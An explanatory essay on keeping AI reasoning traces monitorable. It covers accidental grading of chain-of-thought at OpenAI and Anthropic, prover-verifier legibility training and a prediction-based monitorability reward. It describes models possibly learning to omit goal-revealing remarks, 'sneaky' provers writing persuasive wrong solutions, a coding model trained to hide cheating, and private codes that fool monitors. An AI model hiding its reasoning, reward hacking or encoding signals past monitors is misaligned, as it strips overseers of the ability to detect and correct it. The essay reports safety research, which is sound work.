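In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen reasoning traces during part of the reinforcement learning for some of its recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The error affected under 3.8% of training samples in the worst case, and 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found it with a new system that scans training runs for graded traces.

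OpenAI's researchers looked for damage in several ways. They compared scores from graders that could see the trace with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference. Their measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Retraining GPT-5.4 Instant made no difference to this measure, but they didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also ran separate experiments in which they deliberately graded traces. Several properties of the traces didn't change, even though all but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any released model had. They concluded that a substantial loss of monitorability was unlikely.

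The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose one in a thousand of the affected traces mentions a goal the developers wouldn't want, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 0.015 × 0.001 of all samples, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might then learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so a general measure of monitorability wouldn't change.

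Comparing graders can't rule this out, because small changes in a grader's instructions also change some of its scores, and that variation could easily hide an effect on 1% of scores. Even 15 in a million may not be negligible, because a tiny fraction of a frontier training run may be larger than an entire academic experiment. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its runs.

Redwood estimated a perhaps 3% chance that the error had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs. Even if it had, Redwood expected the trace to reveal most attempts to cause harm. The suppression would do more to hide evidence that the model had such goals at all. The review also relies on OpenAI's word that some possibilities were unlikely, since OpenAI couldn't share its reasons.

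Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's traces.

Redwood nonetheless warns against focusing only on accidental grading. Developers also train new models on text written by older ones, which could pass on an uninformative style of reasoning. This may matter more than a grader seeing a small share of the traces.

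### Rewarding solutions that a weaker reader can check

Leaving reasoning ungraded can also make it unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers to primary-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

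The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover had to write convincing solutions that were correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. They trained the verifier to tell the two kinds apart, and repeated the process over several rounds.

The sneaky prover separates legibility from persuasiveness by continually giving the verifier persuasive wrong solutions to learn from. A persuasive style makes a reader accept more solutions of every kind, as the explanations did in Cai and colleagues' experiment, while a legible style should help the reader accept right solutions and reject wrong ones. A developer who measures only approval can't tell the two styles apart.

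The method partly worked. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before training, and more of the solutions were right. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers describe that test as a pilot with possible design flaws.

Even so, the most successful version of the reward could favour a defensible error over an unconvincing truth. Let s be how much more convincing the verifier finds a solution than the average of the prover's attempts at that problem. The helpful prover then earned:

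| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with s above 0 | s |
| Wrong, with s above 0 | −s |
| Correct or wrong, with s at or below 0 | −1 |

A correct solution that is slightly less convincing than average earns −1, while a wrong one with s = 0.3 earns −0.3. The highest rewards still go to solutions that are both correct and convincing, so the prover improved overall. A reward that always put correctness first never scored a wrong solution above a correct one, but training with it went less well.

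Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner's model reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model rewarded only for right answers. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model, the solver, find the answer and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. When the solver is wrong, the translator gets a lower reward for a more convincing translation.

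With small models, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for a single model trained in the original way. The single model had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also needn't describe how the solver reached its answer, so it can help someone check the result without helping a monitor understand the solver.

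Both methods require problems with known answers, because the developer has to tell the verifier which solutions are wrong. For advice or strategy, developers usually have only a reader's judgement, and the reader may again reward persuasiveness.

### Training without a reader

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took the reader out of the reward. They reasoned that a monitor can use a trace only if it helps predict what the model does next, and that this is measurable without asking anyone's opinion. For a prompt x, the model writes n traces, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output, o₁ to oₙ. The reward for trace i is

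rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose that a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace but an average of 0.2 across all the traces for that prompt. The reward is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If every trace made the answer equally likely, the reward would be zero, however impressive the traces sounded.

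A model could cheat by developing a private code in which an innocent phrase signals a particular output. The researchers therefore also penalised changes in what the model does after a given trace, which discourages new codes but does not rule them out.

One test started with a model that had become harder to monitor because it had learned to write shorter traces. On a set of science questions, the training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

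They also applied the new training to a programming model that they had trained to hide its cheating. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating programs before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model's cheating also fell from 86% of cases to 27%. Most of the improvement came from the model switching to honest solutions, and less from it admitting to cheating.

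The training helped ordinary models too. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting, from part of a trace, whether the response would be safe. But these were all controlled tests, and Anwar and colleagues don't yet know whether the gains would last through further training or extend to stronger models.

When no grader reads the reasoning, the reward gives a model no direct incentive to be persuasive. It doesn't require sound reasoning either, since a trace containing a bad argument for a wrong answer can predict that answer very well.
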